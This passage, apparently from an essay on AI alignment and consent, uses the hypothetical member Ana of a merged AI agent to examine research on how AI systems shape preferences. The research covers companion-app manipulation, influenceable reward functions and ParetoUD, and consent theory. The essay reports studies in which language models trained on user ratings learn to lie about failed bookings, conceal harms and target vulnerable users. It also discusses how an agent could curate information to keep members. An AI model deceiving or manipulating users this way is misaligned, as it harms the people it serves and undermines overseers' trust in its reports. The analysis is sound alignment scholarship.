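Heavy-handed appeals can also backfire. In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read one of the replies. Their intention to quit the app, on a 100-point scale, averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you", and 74 after a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. After the hint it was 43, no worse than after the neutral reply, although people rated the hint as more manipulative. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intention to manipulate them. If the merged agent pleaded with Ana, she would probably want to leave more.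 A mild remark that next month's energy deal looks interesting might delay her without annoying her.

Those farewells followed one short conversation, whereas Ana has dealt with the merged agent for years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study of how attachment develops, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings, and took a friendly interest in the user.

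The researchers measured liking and wanting separately. Liking was how engaging and likeable people found the AI. Wanting included how sad they felt when conversations ended and whether they meant to seek AI companionship in future. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4. Wanting did not fade this way. Over the month, people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with cold ones, and by the end about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Ana might similarly feel little attachment to the merged agent until the week she tried to leave it.

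Many possible effects did not appear. Four weeks with a warm version did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health, and they found it no more helpful than a cold one. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, which suggests that the merged agent's knowledge of Ana would not by itself make her attached to it. In a parallel trial with 1,506 other people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later.

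Kirk and colleagues also sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell, and 23% came to want it more while liking it less. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because everyone had to fall into one of the four groups and many people who used cold versions fell into this one too. About one more person fell into it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

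This kind of attachment could keep Ana in the merged agent without changing anything she believes or values. She might think leaving was a good idea, find the merged agent tiresome, and still feel miserable whenever she started to leave.

### How long the changes last

Much of a single conversation's effect on attitudes usually fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with an AI shifted political attitudes 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

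Changes in feelings may fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes, some of them about how Republicans think about the environment. Those who did felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the effect had gone within a week, leaving a small one of about 0.15 standard deviations. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI tutor's advantage over a textbook in correcting false beliefs had shrunk two months later, though people who had used either still did better than people who had used neither.

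One exception is *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which followed 400 people and found that a reflective conversation with an AI made them more intellectually humble. The effect was moderate, at 0.41 standard deviations, and had not faded after 14 days. This also shows that an AI's influence can be good for the person. If the merged agent used such conversations to help Ana question her own reasoning and its advice, she would be better able to decide whether to leave.

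The fading of the effect protects Ana less than it protected the people in these experiments, because she keeps talking to the merged agent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each monthly conversation lowers her wish to leave by 10 points, and that 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. Her wish to leave would be down 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and the drop would level off just below 17. So repeated conversations would keep the effect going, but it would not grow without limit.

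This assumes that each conversation is as persuasive as the last, but later ones could be more or less persuasive. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who used a chatbot to judge true and false claims over four weeks. The chatbot kept correcting their mistakes, and its influence may have grown. But when they judged claims alone just after using it, their accuracy fell by nearly 8 percentage points a week. Their accuracy partly recovered between sessions, which suggests that some of the fall came from tiredness or from relying on the chatbot. Ana seldom goes a week without the merged agent, so she has few chances to recover in this way.

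### Whether advice reaches values

Most of these experiments changed opinions about policies or feelings about a group or a chatbot. A change in values would be more fundamental. If Ana no longer valued making her own decisions, the facts about life outside the merged agent would hardly matter to her.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing such a change. Fifty-three young adults rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed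 with a neutral chatbot barely moved.

The design makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary drift in the ratings. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they had much less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger experiment that pushed some ratings away from the middle would be more convincing. The chatbot also had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

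Even if the shifts are real, judging one manager less harshly is a much smaller change than giving up a principle. Sharma and colleagues define values as deeper principles that guide people across many situations, and they found no conversation in their main sample in which a user had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement. But their method relied on users recognising the problem and saying so in the same conversation, so it could easily have missed people whose values changed without their noticing. There is therefore strong evidence that AI advice can change Ana's beliefs, but little evidence that it can change her values.

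### What carries over to Ana

A merged agent would probably have more influence than these systems. The participants used a single product for between a few minutes and four weeks, and most of what they read and heard came from elsewhere. The merged agent has interacted with Ana for years and selects much of her news as well as her advice. It could also combine the methods, for example by not mentioning the households that did well outside it and then praising her caution.

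Other differences point the opposite way. Most participants had little at stake, while Ana has strong reasons to get the decision right. In the persuasion and writing experiments, researchers also set up the AI to push people in a particular direction, so the results show only what such systems can do. The companion apps are more worrying because they were commercial products behaving as they usually do. Whether a merged agent would behave like these apps depends partly on what it gains when members stay.

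Information from outside the merged agent would probably help Ana more against some of these influences than others. A neighbour who left and is glad to have done so could tell her the fact that the agent omitted, or remind her what she loses by staying. The neighbour could help less with attachment, since Ana may already agree that she ought to go. And if Ana has come to believe something false because the agent kept agreeing with her, she may not think she needs a second opinion.

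Ana would also need to find a neighbour who had heard something different, but the other 4,999 households have been getting their news and advice from the same agent. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population.

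## When an AI system gains by changing its users' preferences

Companion apps gain when people put off saying goodbye. A merged agent might gain from changing Ana even if nobody built it to keep members, because nothing in its combined objective rules out satisfying her by changing what she wants. If that were easier than getting her more of what she already wants, a capable agent might well end up doing it.

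### Preferences as something the agent can change

Designers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system acts, the world changes, a reward function scores the step, and the system tries to get the highest total over many steps. The reward function normally stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's cognitive state, written θ, includes everything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change her θ.

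The scores are what a good method for learning preferences would produce if she were asked, in that state, to rate each option. They don't measure how well her life is going. A bad mood or a false belief can therefore change them as easily as a change of values can.

To say that a system influenced Ana, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how her preferences, θ, would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, influences her if it makes some sequence of states more or less likely than under that baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy for that objective influences her. Neither definition requires intention, so an agent that changed Ana's preferences only as a side effect of cutting her bills would still have influenced her.

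### Ana over ten periods

In a made-up version of Ana's case, she is either wary of the merged agent or content with it, and she starts out wary. In each of ten periods, the agent sends her either plain information about her membership or curated information that omits anything unsettling. Plain information doesn't change her attitude, but one period of curated information makes her permanently content. She scores each period as follows.

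| | Ana when wary | Ana when content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain information | +1 | −1 |
| Curated information | −6 | +4 |

When the user is wary, she hates the idea of an agent choosing facts to soothe her. Once she is content, she likes the reassuring reports and finds the plain ones tiresome. For now, we will treat sending plain information as inaction by the agent.

The agent wants the highest total over the ten periods, but Ana can give the same report two different scores, so its designers have to decide which of them counts. Write R(a; θ) for the score that Ana in state θ gives to action a. Her state is θ1 at the start, θ2 after one period, and θ11 after all ten. Three natural totals are:

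- real-time reward, R(a1; θ1) + R(a2; θ2) + ... + R(a10; θ10), which uses her opinion at the time;
- initial reward, R(a1; θ1) + R(a2; θ1) + ... + R(a10; θ1), which uses her opinion at the start;
- final reward, R(a1; θ11) + R(a2; θ11) + ... + R(a10; θ11), which uses her opinion at the end.

| | Curated throughout | Plain throughout | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 10 | Curated |
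| Initial reward, if she starts wary | −60 | 10 | Plain |
| Initial reward, if she starts content | 40 | −10 | Curated |
| Final reward | 40 | 10 | Curated |

Under real-time reward, curating loses 6 points in the first period and gains 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 30. Over three periods it would total 2 points, compared with 3 for plain information. Over four it would total 6, compared with 4, and its lead would grow with each additional period.

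Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a person has two possible states and can change only once, from the first to the second. If she would score life after the change higher, on average per period, than the best the system could offer without changing her, then changing her always gives a higher total real-time reward once the system plans far enough ahead. The size of the initial loss affects only how far ahead it must plan. If wary Ana scored the first curated period at −600, curating would still give the higher total from the 202nd period on.

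The fact that 30 is more than 10 shows that the agent has made Ana better off only if wary Ana's points and content Ana's points measure the same thing. If wary Ana knew how the agent would use her answer, she could score the first curated period at −100, and plain information would score higher overall. Content Ana could then claim that each curated period was worth +40, which would put curating ahead again, and the scores don't determine where this should stop.

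Real-time reward can even favour influence that a person opposes both before and after it changes her. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before she changes, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both cases, but over ten periods constant influence totals 180 and inaction totals 50, because she scores both options higher once she has changed. Sen found the same weakness in measures of satisfaction, but here an agent would be exploiting it.

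Under initial reward, the agent gets no credit for changing Ana's mind. This protects her if she starts wary, but locks her into contentment if she starts content. If, contrary to the example, talking to a neighbour could make her wary again, the agent would still be using the scores from when she was content, so it would curate her information until she was content again, whatever she now wanted.

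An agent that ignores changes in someone's preferences can still cause them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximised reward according to his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it.

Final reward has the advantage that people often judge things better in hindsight, but it constrains the agent least of the three. Ana scored the first curated period at −6 when it happened, but it now counts as +4 because she has changed her mind about it. Even an agent planning for only one period would curate, because curating scores 4 instead of 1.

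Some existing systems are trained on objectives similar to these. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training chatbots on people's ratings comes close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues say that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions, so they show what behaviour the training encourages, not exactly what a product will do.

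### Why asking Ana again doesn't help

Continuing to ask Ana what she wants may not solve the problem, because the agent's curating changes her answer. Before it has curated anything, she says she wants plain information, and an agent using initial reward will send it. After even one curated period, she says she wants more of the same. That answer is sincere and current, but it is also a result of the curating. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining a system on fresh preferences, which may only record the state the system put the person in.

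Sticking to her first answer isn't clearly right either. In one of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it may be respecting her better judgement or overruling an adult who has changed her mind.

The scores alone don't determine which answer should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who would hate to be shown conspiracy theories but would want more of them once he believed them, and Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising but is glad of the nudges once she has some energy. They give both cases the same numbers, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and quite a few would want it to nudge Diana. Likewise, if we replaced Ana's curated information with lessons in running her own finances, which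 she hated at first and later valued, every total in the table would stay the same. To treat the two cases differently, an agent needs information about how the change happened, which the scores don't contain.

### ParetoUD, or a veto for every possible Ana

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, ParetoUD. It accepts a policy only if the policy ranks at least as high as inaction under every θ the person could reach. They call such policies unambiguously desirable (UD). Among these, the agent must choose one that is Pareto-optimal, with the person's possible states treated as separate principals.

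Suppose the agent curates in k of the ten periods. Wary Ana scores this policy at 10 − 7k and inaction at 10, so she vetoes even one curated period. Content Ana would score the same policy at −10 + 5k, so she would like more curating, but her support can't override the veto. ParetoUD therefore allows only plain information.

The idea comes from game theory, where a participation constraint requires a deal to leave each party at least as well off as no deal would. Here the parties are one person's possible selves. The rule sometimes permits influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible future selves, one a cook and the other a teacher, disagree about which job is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so an assistant may encourage either choice.

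Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule always permits inaction, so an agent following it would probably do nothing in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if it permits no action, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

The word "reachable" creates a more serious problem for Ana. Suppose designers apply ParetoUD only after she has become content for good. She can no longer become wary, so wary Ana loses her veto. The only remaining Ana scores ten curated periods at 40 and ten plain ones at −10, so the rule now requires the agent to curate. The rule would have protected her before the change, but now it entrenches that change. Designers could keep wary Ana on the list even though she can't return, which would block the curating. But they would then have to decide which of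 a person's past or imagined selves deserve a veto, and the rule was attractive because it avoided such judgements.

### What counts as doing nothing

The discussion so far has treated giving plain information as inaction, but that was a choice. A merged agent that supplies most of Ana's news can't avoid influencing her preferences. If it stopped informing her, she would miss her bills and planning notices, and that would change her too.

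Changing the baseline can change whether ParetoUD permits curating, even if Ana and her scores for the two kinds of report stay the same. Suppose inaction means silence, and Ana would score each silent period at −8 whether she was wary or content. Ten silent periods then total −80 by either set of scores. Ten curated periods total −60 by wary Ana's scores and 40 by content Ana's, so curating now scores higher than inaction by both sets. Plain information also scores higher than inaction by both, and neither policy is better than the other by both, so ParetoUD would let the agent choose either.

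Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty when they ask what a platform's algorithm amplifies. They have compared the algorithm with chronological posts, random posts, other algorithms, and having no platform at all. Ana's case allows at least as many comparisons. For example, she could have kept her own delegate, joined a smaller coalition, or belonged to the same merged agent with an outside body writing its reports. Nobody can observe how she would have turned out in any of these cases. Households that never joined might be a rough guide, but they probably differed from her to begin with, and the merged agent may have changed their energy prices and their wetland too.

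Comparing Ana with herself a year earlier would be easier, but each year's influence would become part of the next year's baseline, so small changes could add up to a large one that no yearly comparison would show. Carroll and colleagues argue that the baseline is still useful for theory, and that designers should be more cautious about influencing users where it is especially hard to define. That advice is sensible, but following it wouldn't show how much of Ana's contentment the merged agent caused.

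### Constructive Alignment and the contented member

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, and that much of this shaping is harmless or good. They would have designers govern the influence instead of trying to remove it. Their model separates what a person believes from what she wants, and divides her wants into momentary urges, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. The system tries to raise its best estimate of her well-being, subject to five constraints:

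- Inner coherence: the layers of her preferences should not conflict too much over time.
- Reflective endorsement: judged by her preferences at the end, she should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind her preferences should not grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

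Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. The model measures Ana's dissatisfaction from θT, her preference state at the end, and requires it to stay below a set limit. After ten curated periods, she scores what happened at 40, and replacing any of those periods with a plain one would lower the total by 5. She has no dissatisfaction, so the policy passes. An adapted member gives this kind of endorsement. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a stretch of time. That would help if the stretch included a period when Ana was still wary.

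Adaptation can also make the coherence and empowerment constraints easier to meet. A member who wants to leave but stays has a conflict between her wishes and her commitments. If she stops wanting to leave, the conflict disappears and her coherence improves, even though she has only given up. If a member contentedly gives the same answer every month, the system has little doubt about what she wants, so the empowerment constraint requires it to do less to keep her options open. She might then lose a way to leave because she had stopped asking for one.

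The epistemic integrity constraint is more useful. If Ana wants to stay because the agent led her to believe, wrongly, that departing households lose money, the agent has violated the constraint. But sour grapes can begin with a true belief, such as that an energy contract has seven years left. Attachment may not involve a belief at all. The constraint also does not cover moral disagreements, so it would not apply if the agent persuaded Ana that leaving was selfish.

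That leaves bounded influence. At each step, the system measures the distance between the preferences it expects Ana to have and those she would have on the baseline. It must keep each distance under one limit and their sum under another. Suppose Ana's wish to belong, on a scale of 0 to 100, would have stayed at 20 on the baseline, but the system expects it to rise to 30, 40 and then 50. The distances are 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 60, so a limit of 50 on the sum would rule this out.

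The result then depends on the baseline of 20. If designers used the average member as the baseline, and other members' wish to belong had also risen to 50, the gap would be zero. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies with the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They add that staying close to what would happen without intervention is a poor aim when that would involve addiction or discrimination. They offer the five constraints as one possible set and leave the limits and baselines open. In theory, the constraints can restrain an agent that aims to keep Ana, but only if someone outside the agent chooses the baseline.

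### What merging adds

Carroll and colleagues mostly consider one person and one system. An agent that pursues a combined objective for thousands of members has further reasons to change their preferences.

A merged agent can gain by making its members easier to satisfy, because they then cost less. Suppose a wary household needs £200 a year in better deals to stay satisfied, and a content one needs £50. If all 5,000 households went from wary to content, the agent would save £750,000 a year. Ana's own delegate could spend its savings only on Ana, but a merged agent can spend them on members who are harder to please.

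When Ana leaves, she also takes her savings and her share of the bargaining power with her. This loss to the other households can undo the protection that initial reward gave her. Suppose plain information would lead her to leave, and she would score life outside at +1 a period. Curated information would keep her in, at −6 by her original, wary scores, so she would lose 7 points a period. If her staying gave each of the other 4,999 households more than about 0.0014 points a period, their combined gain would outweigh her loss. The agent would then curate her information even though it was using the preferences she had when she joined.

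Agreement among members is valuable to the agent too. If Ana wants a wetland and Ben wants cheap energy, any decision disappoints one of them, but if they come to want the same thing, the agent can satisfy both. Carroll and colleagues find this incentive in work by Parkes and Procaccia (2013) on groups whose preferences change. In that work, the best policy may begin with actions everybody dislikes, if these lead people to agree later. An agent might bring about agreement by sending all its members the same news. Kanwal and Tran expect the problem to be harder with many users, because people's preferences affect one another. If Ana became content, she might well reassure a neighbour who was still wary.

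Designers could extend ParetoUD by giving a veto to every possible self of every member. With two possible selves per household, there would be 10,000 vetoes. The merged agent could then have traded away the wetland only if the rest of its policy made up for the loss by the standards of both the wary Ana and the content Ana. That would have protected her, but it would also block many of the trades that make merging worthwhile.

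### What models learn when they train on user feedback

The formal model shows what the best policy would be, but a real system might never find it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests whether language models do. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

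In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

In another setting, closer to Ana's case, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that users would not realistically all react this way, but suggest that a model could learn to pick out those who would.

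They tested that idea in conversations that resembled therapy. Only some of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging violence, theft or drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged such behaviour only in them. In a merged agent of 5,000 households, 2% would be 100 households. The other 4,900 could truthfully say that the agent had always treated them well, and a survey of average satisfaction would show nothing wrong.

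The remedies were only partly effective. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the data often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help either, because the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A merged agent might likewise explain, perhaps without any sign of deceit, that it had kept the news from Ana for her peace of mind.

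The harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters. But the experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only a turn or two. When the researchers tried planning over up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models behaved no worse. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to win approval by deceiving people, but weak evidence that it would learn to reshape someone's preferences over several years. In a lower-stakes study with real people, Wen and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models trained on human approval misled the people checking their answers.

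Later experiments added competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the largest could have started from a low base. Still, deception and disinformation rose even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. If several merged agents competed for the same households, each might face similar pressure, and an agent that reported its own failures honestly could lose members to one that didn't.

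There are signs of the problem outside the laboratory. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to treat agreeing with people as supporting them, and notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in people's ratings carries over into a model's behaviour. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train on such ratings.) Flattery falls well short of changing what someone values, but it can arise in the same way, without anyone asking for it.

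### When the agent has nothing to gain

An agent has no incentive to influence members if it can't affect their preferences, or if it would never gain by changing them. Suppose Ana, when content, scored curated information at only +1, the same as she scores plain information when wary. Sending curated information would lose the agent 7 points in the first period that it could never make up, so it would send plain information however far ahead it planned.

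Limiting how far ahead the agent plans can remove its reason to curate, since curating loses over three periods, but it can also make the agent overlook later losses from influence. Suppose that from period six a neighbour checks Ana's reports with her, so that curating no longer works, and that if the earlier reports were curated, she distrusts the agent and scores everything afterwards at −6. An agent planning ten periods ahead would send plain information, because curating from the start would total −20. An agent planning five periods ahead would curate, because it would expect 10 from curating and 5 from plain information. Clickbait similarly wins clicks now and loses trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

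It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A system that considers only one report at a time, choosing each by its predicted effect on renewals, may settle on the same policy as one that plans far ahead if it regularly retrains on the results.

Designers could weaken the incentive by changing who scores the agent. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, whereas it can exploit anything it has learned about a user. If outsiders unknown to the merged agent scored its reports, it would gain less from information about what soothes Ana. The households could also agree, before joining, to score the agent on measures that don't depend on their mood, such as the size of a bill or the accuracy of a forecast. The agent would then gain no more from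 a content member than from a wary one, unless wary members were more likely to leave and take their resources with them. To remove that motive too, the households would have to ensure that a departure did the others little harm.

Ana's preferences could change even if the agent has no incentive to change them. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the agent has no such incentive if at least one of its best policies leaves her preferences on their baseline path, but it might follow another of those policies that moves them off that path. A long energy contract could also make her less willing to leave, whichever agent had signed it.

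## Consent judged by the member's own reflection and history

At the start of Ana's fifth year as a member, the merged agent asks her to renew her membership, and she agrees. If her renewal is valid, it permits the merged agent to do things with her money that would otherwise wrong her, just as her permission lets a neighbour borrow her bicycle when taking it would otherwise be theft.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains this power by the value of autonomy, and distinguishes two kinds. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine what happens. Ana clearly has the last word on renewing, but it is less clear that the commitments behind her answer are her own. Her answer could have any of three histories:

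- She learned something. Part of the wetland survived, and the planning office told her that the members' agreement with the developer protects it. Each departure weakens that agreement, so leaving would do the wetland more harm.
- She gave up. She believed, correctly, that leaving would take years of trouble, and after some months she no longer wanted to.
- The merged agent steered her. It told her about two households that lost money after leaving and omitted forty that did well.

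### What makes consent valid

The usual conditions for valid consent come from medical ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent must be sufficiently competent, informed and voluntary. A member whose preferences have adapted to membership can seem to meet all three.

Competence is the ability to make a particular decision. Ana can read a contract and work out what she would give up by leaving, and losing interest in leaving doesn't make her worse at either.

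How much Ana needs to be told depends on the standard of disclosure. A doctor might have to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this patient would find relevant given her own values. The last standard seems the most respectful, but adaptation can weaken it. In her first year, Ana would have wanted to know how independent households were managing. Now that she doesn't care about independence, the merged agent could leave this out and still tell her everything she considers relevant. The reasonable-person standard protects her better because it doesn't change when her wants do.

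As for voluntariness, most philosophers think that coercion requires, roughly, a threat that a person who refuses will end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be, and nobody threatened Ana. Some writers also doubt the consent of people who have no decent alternative. The encyclopedia gives a strong counterexample, in which a rich patient must choose between a very unpleasant drug and death, and her doctor may obviously give her the drug if she agrees. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options. The offer to renew did not reduce Ana's options, since the energy contracts had made leaving difficult years earlier.

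These conditions concern what Ana knows and what pressure she is under when she chooses. They don't cover how she came to have the preferences she bases her choice on.

### Invalid consent and regrettable consent

Someone who doubts Ana's consent might mean that it doesn't permit what the merged agent does, or that it does but is regrettable. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, gives a simple case of invalid consent, in which a man agrees to pay someone who has credibly threatened to beat him up. By contrast, people who agreed to life-saving amputations after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti gave valid consent to something nobody would want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operations were permissible even if injustice had contributed to the injuries.

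Adaptation can also lead to consent that is valid but regrettable. Enoch imagines a teenager who wants above all to be a composer, learns that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer doing philosophy even to being a great composer. If she then lets someone take her musical instruments, her consent is valid and the taking isn't theft.

If Ana's consent is invalid, the merged agent has no permission to run her affairs and should either obtain proper consent or hand them back. If her consent is only regrettable, the agent may carry on, though other people may have good reason to improve her options. Neither conclusion means anyone should remove her from the merged agent against her will. On Enoch's view, a defect in consent removes one of the usual reasons against interfering, but is not itself a reason to interfere.

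Even valid consent can cover less than it seems to, because people often consent to one option over another. Ana agreed to stay rather than leave on the terms available, but she did not agree to the terms themselves. If the merged agent had wrongly made leaving difficult, her renewal would not excuse it.

A refusal also has to meet a lower standard than consent. Doctors generally may not force surgery on a competent adult who refuses it, even if he has misunderstood the facts and so could not have given informed consent. If membership works the same way, the merged agent could not dismiss Ana's request to leave on the grounds that she was badly informed or only wanted what she couldn't have.

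### Whether Ana endorses her wish to stay

One way to tell whether a desire is a person's own is to ask what she thinks of it. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a desire is less fully hers if she doesn't endorse it or would rather it didn't move her to act. Gerald Dworkin, whom Colburn quotes, defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

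If Ana stays because she dreads paperwork, and despises herself for it, these accounts hold that her wish to stay is not fully her own. The wish is fully hers if she stays because she puts her neighbours before her independence and is glad to be that kind of person. An advantage of this approach is that no outsider has to decide whether membership is good for her.

Marilyn Friedman originally used the case of the obedient wife, whose endorsement of obedience may itself have adapted, as an objection to Dworkin. Friedman thinks the wife may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance to wash the dishes and questions her ideal of obedience. Similarly, Ana might look up the price of a new delegate late at night and feel ashamed because a loyal member wouldn't. On Dworkin's account, her shame would count for more than her curiosity. But she may have acquired the shame from years of membership,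 while the curiosity is left over from before she joined.

Friedman proposed that no level of desire should have special authority, and that people become autonomous by integrating their desires, standards and principles. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, replies that thorough conditioning could also produce a well-integrated person and even keep her whole life coherent. After ten years, Ana might have stopped looking up prices and feel no conflict.

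Enoch presents the hardest case for these views. A woman in a strongly patriarchal society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she wholeheartedly approves. She has no rebellious desire at any level, which seems to make her less autonomous, not more. Frankfurt could answer that if no part of her objects to the preference, there is no self for it to be alien to. Enoch would accept that answer only as a last resort, because it would mean that oppression had completely succeeded.

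Adaptation can spread in stages to every level of a person's preferences. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women because relationships with men are unavailable. The community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer having that preference, and his higher-order preferences adapt in turn. Asking Ana whether she is happy with her wish to stay might likewise reveal only a further adaptation.

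Dworkin saw part of the difficulty and required reflection to be independent of influences that subvert it, such as hypnotic suggestion. But Dworkin had no general rule for separating these from influences that improve reflection. Colburn's idea of covert influence was meant to provide one.

### Whether she would accept how the wish arose

Christman's solution was to consider the desire's history as well. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions in full. In short, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

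- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The test is how Ana would have reacted if she had watched her wish to stay develop, whether or not she has ever examined it. The account can therefore distinguish between two members who want the same things and feel the same way about wanting them.

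However, Ana's reaction depends on when she watches the change. Suppose her wish to leave falls from 60 points to 0 over a year, by 5 points a month. If she could foresee the whole change in January, she would probably resist it. By December she wouldn't mind. If she judged each month's change separately, she might accept all twelve, although she would have rejected the total. As worded, the conditions seem to favour asking her while the change is happening, but they don't specify how much of it she should consider at once.

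The account works less well when something has also shaped the way she reflects. Suppose a neighbour tells her in December about the forty households, and she replies, "I'm glad I didn't know. I used to worry far too much." Her reply counts as acceptance only if her view of worrying is her own, and she may have got it from the merged agent.

Christman's other conditions may not help. The merged agent could leave her reflection uninhibited, or even encourage it by discussing her choices with her every evening and supplying the examples. She could also be rational in Christman's sense, which requires beliefs to be free of obvious inconsistencies, because a one-sided selection of true facts can be consistent. Christman rejects the stricter requirement that there be objectively good reasons for the desire, because it would separate autonomy from the judgements of real people.

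Christman criticised a similar account by Robert Young because severe conditioning could make people identify with a desire even after they learned its source. But Enoch argues that Christman's account has the same problem, since it implies that a sufficiently oppressed person is fully autonomous.

The test can also err in the opposite direction. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that someone might love playing the piano but hate the way a crotchety teacher taught it. Ana might likewise be furious about the forty households but still want to stay after a month's thought. Christman also admits that irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have thought. Whether Ana would have objected to the change might depend on whether she was having a bad day.

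### Agreeing beforehand to be changed

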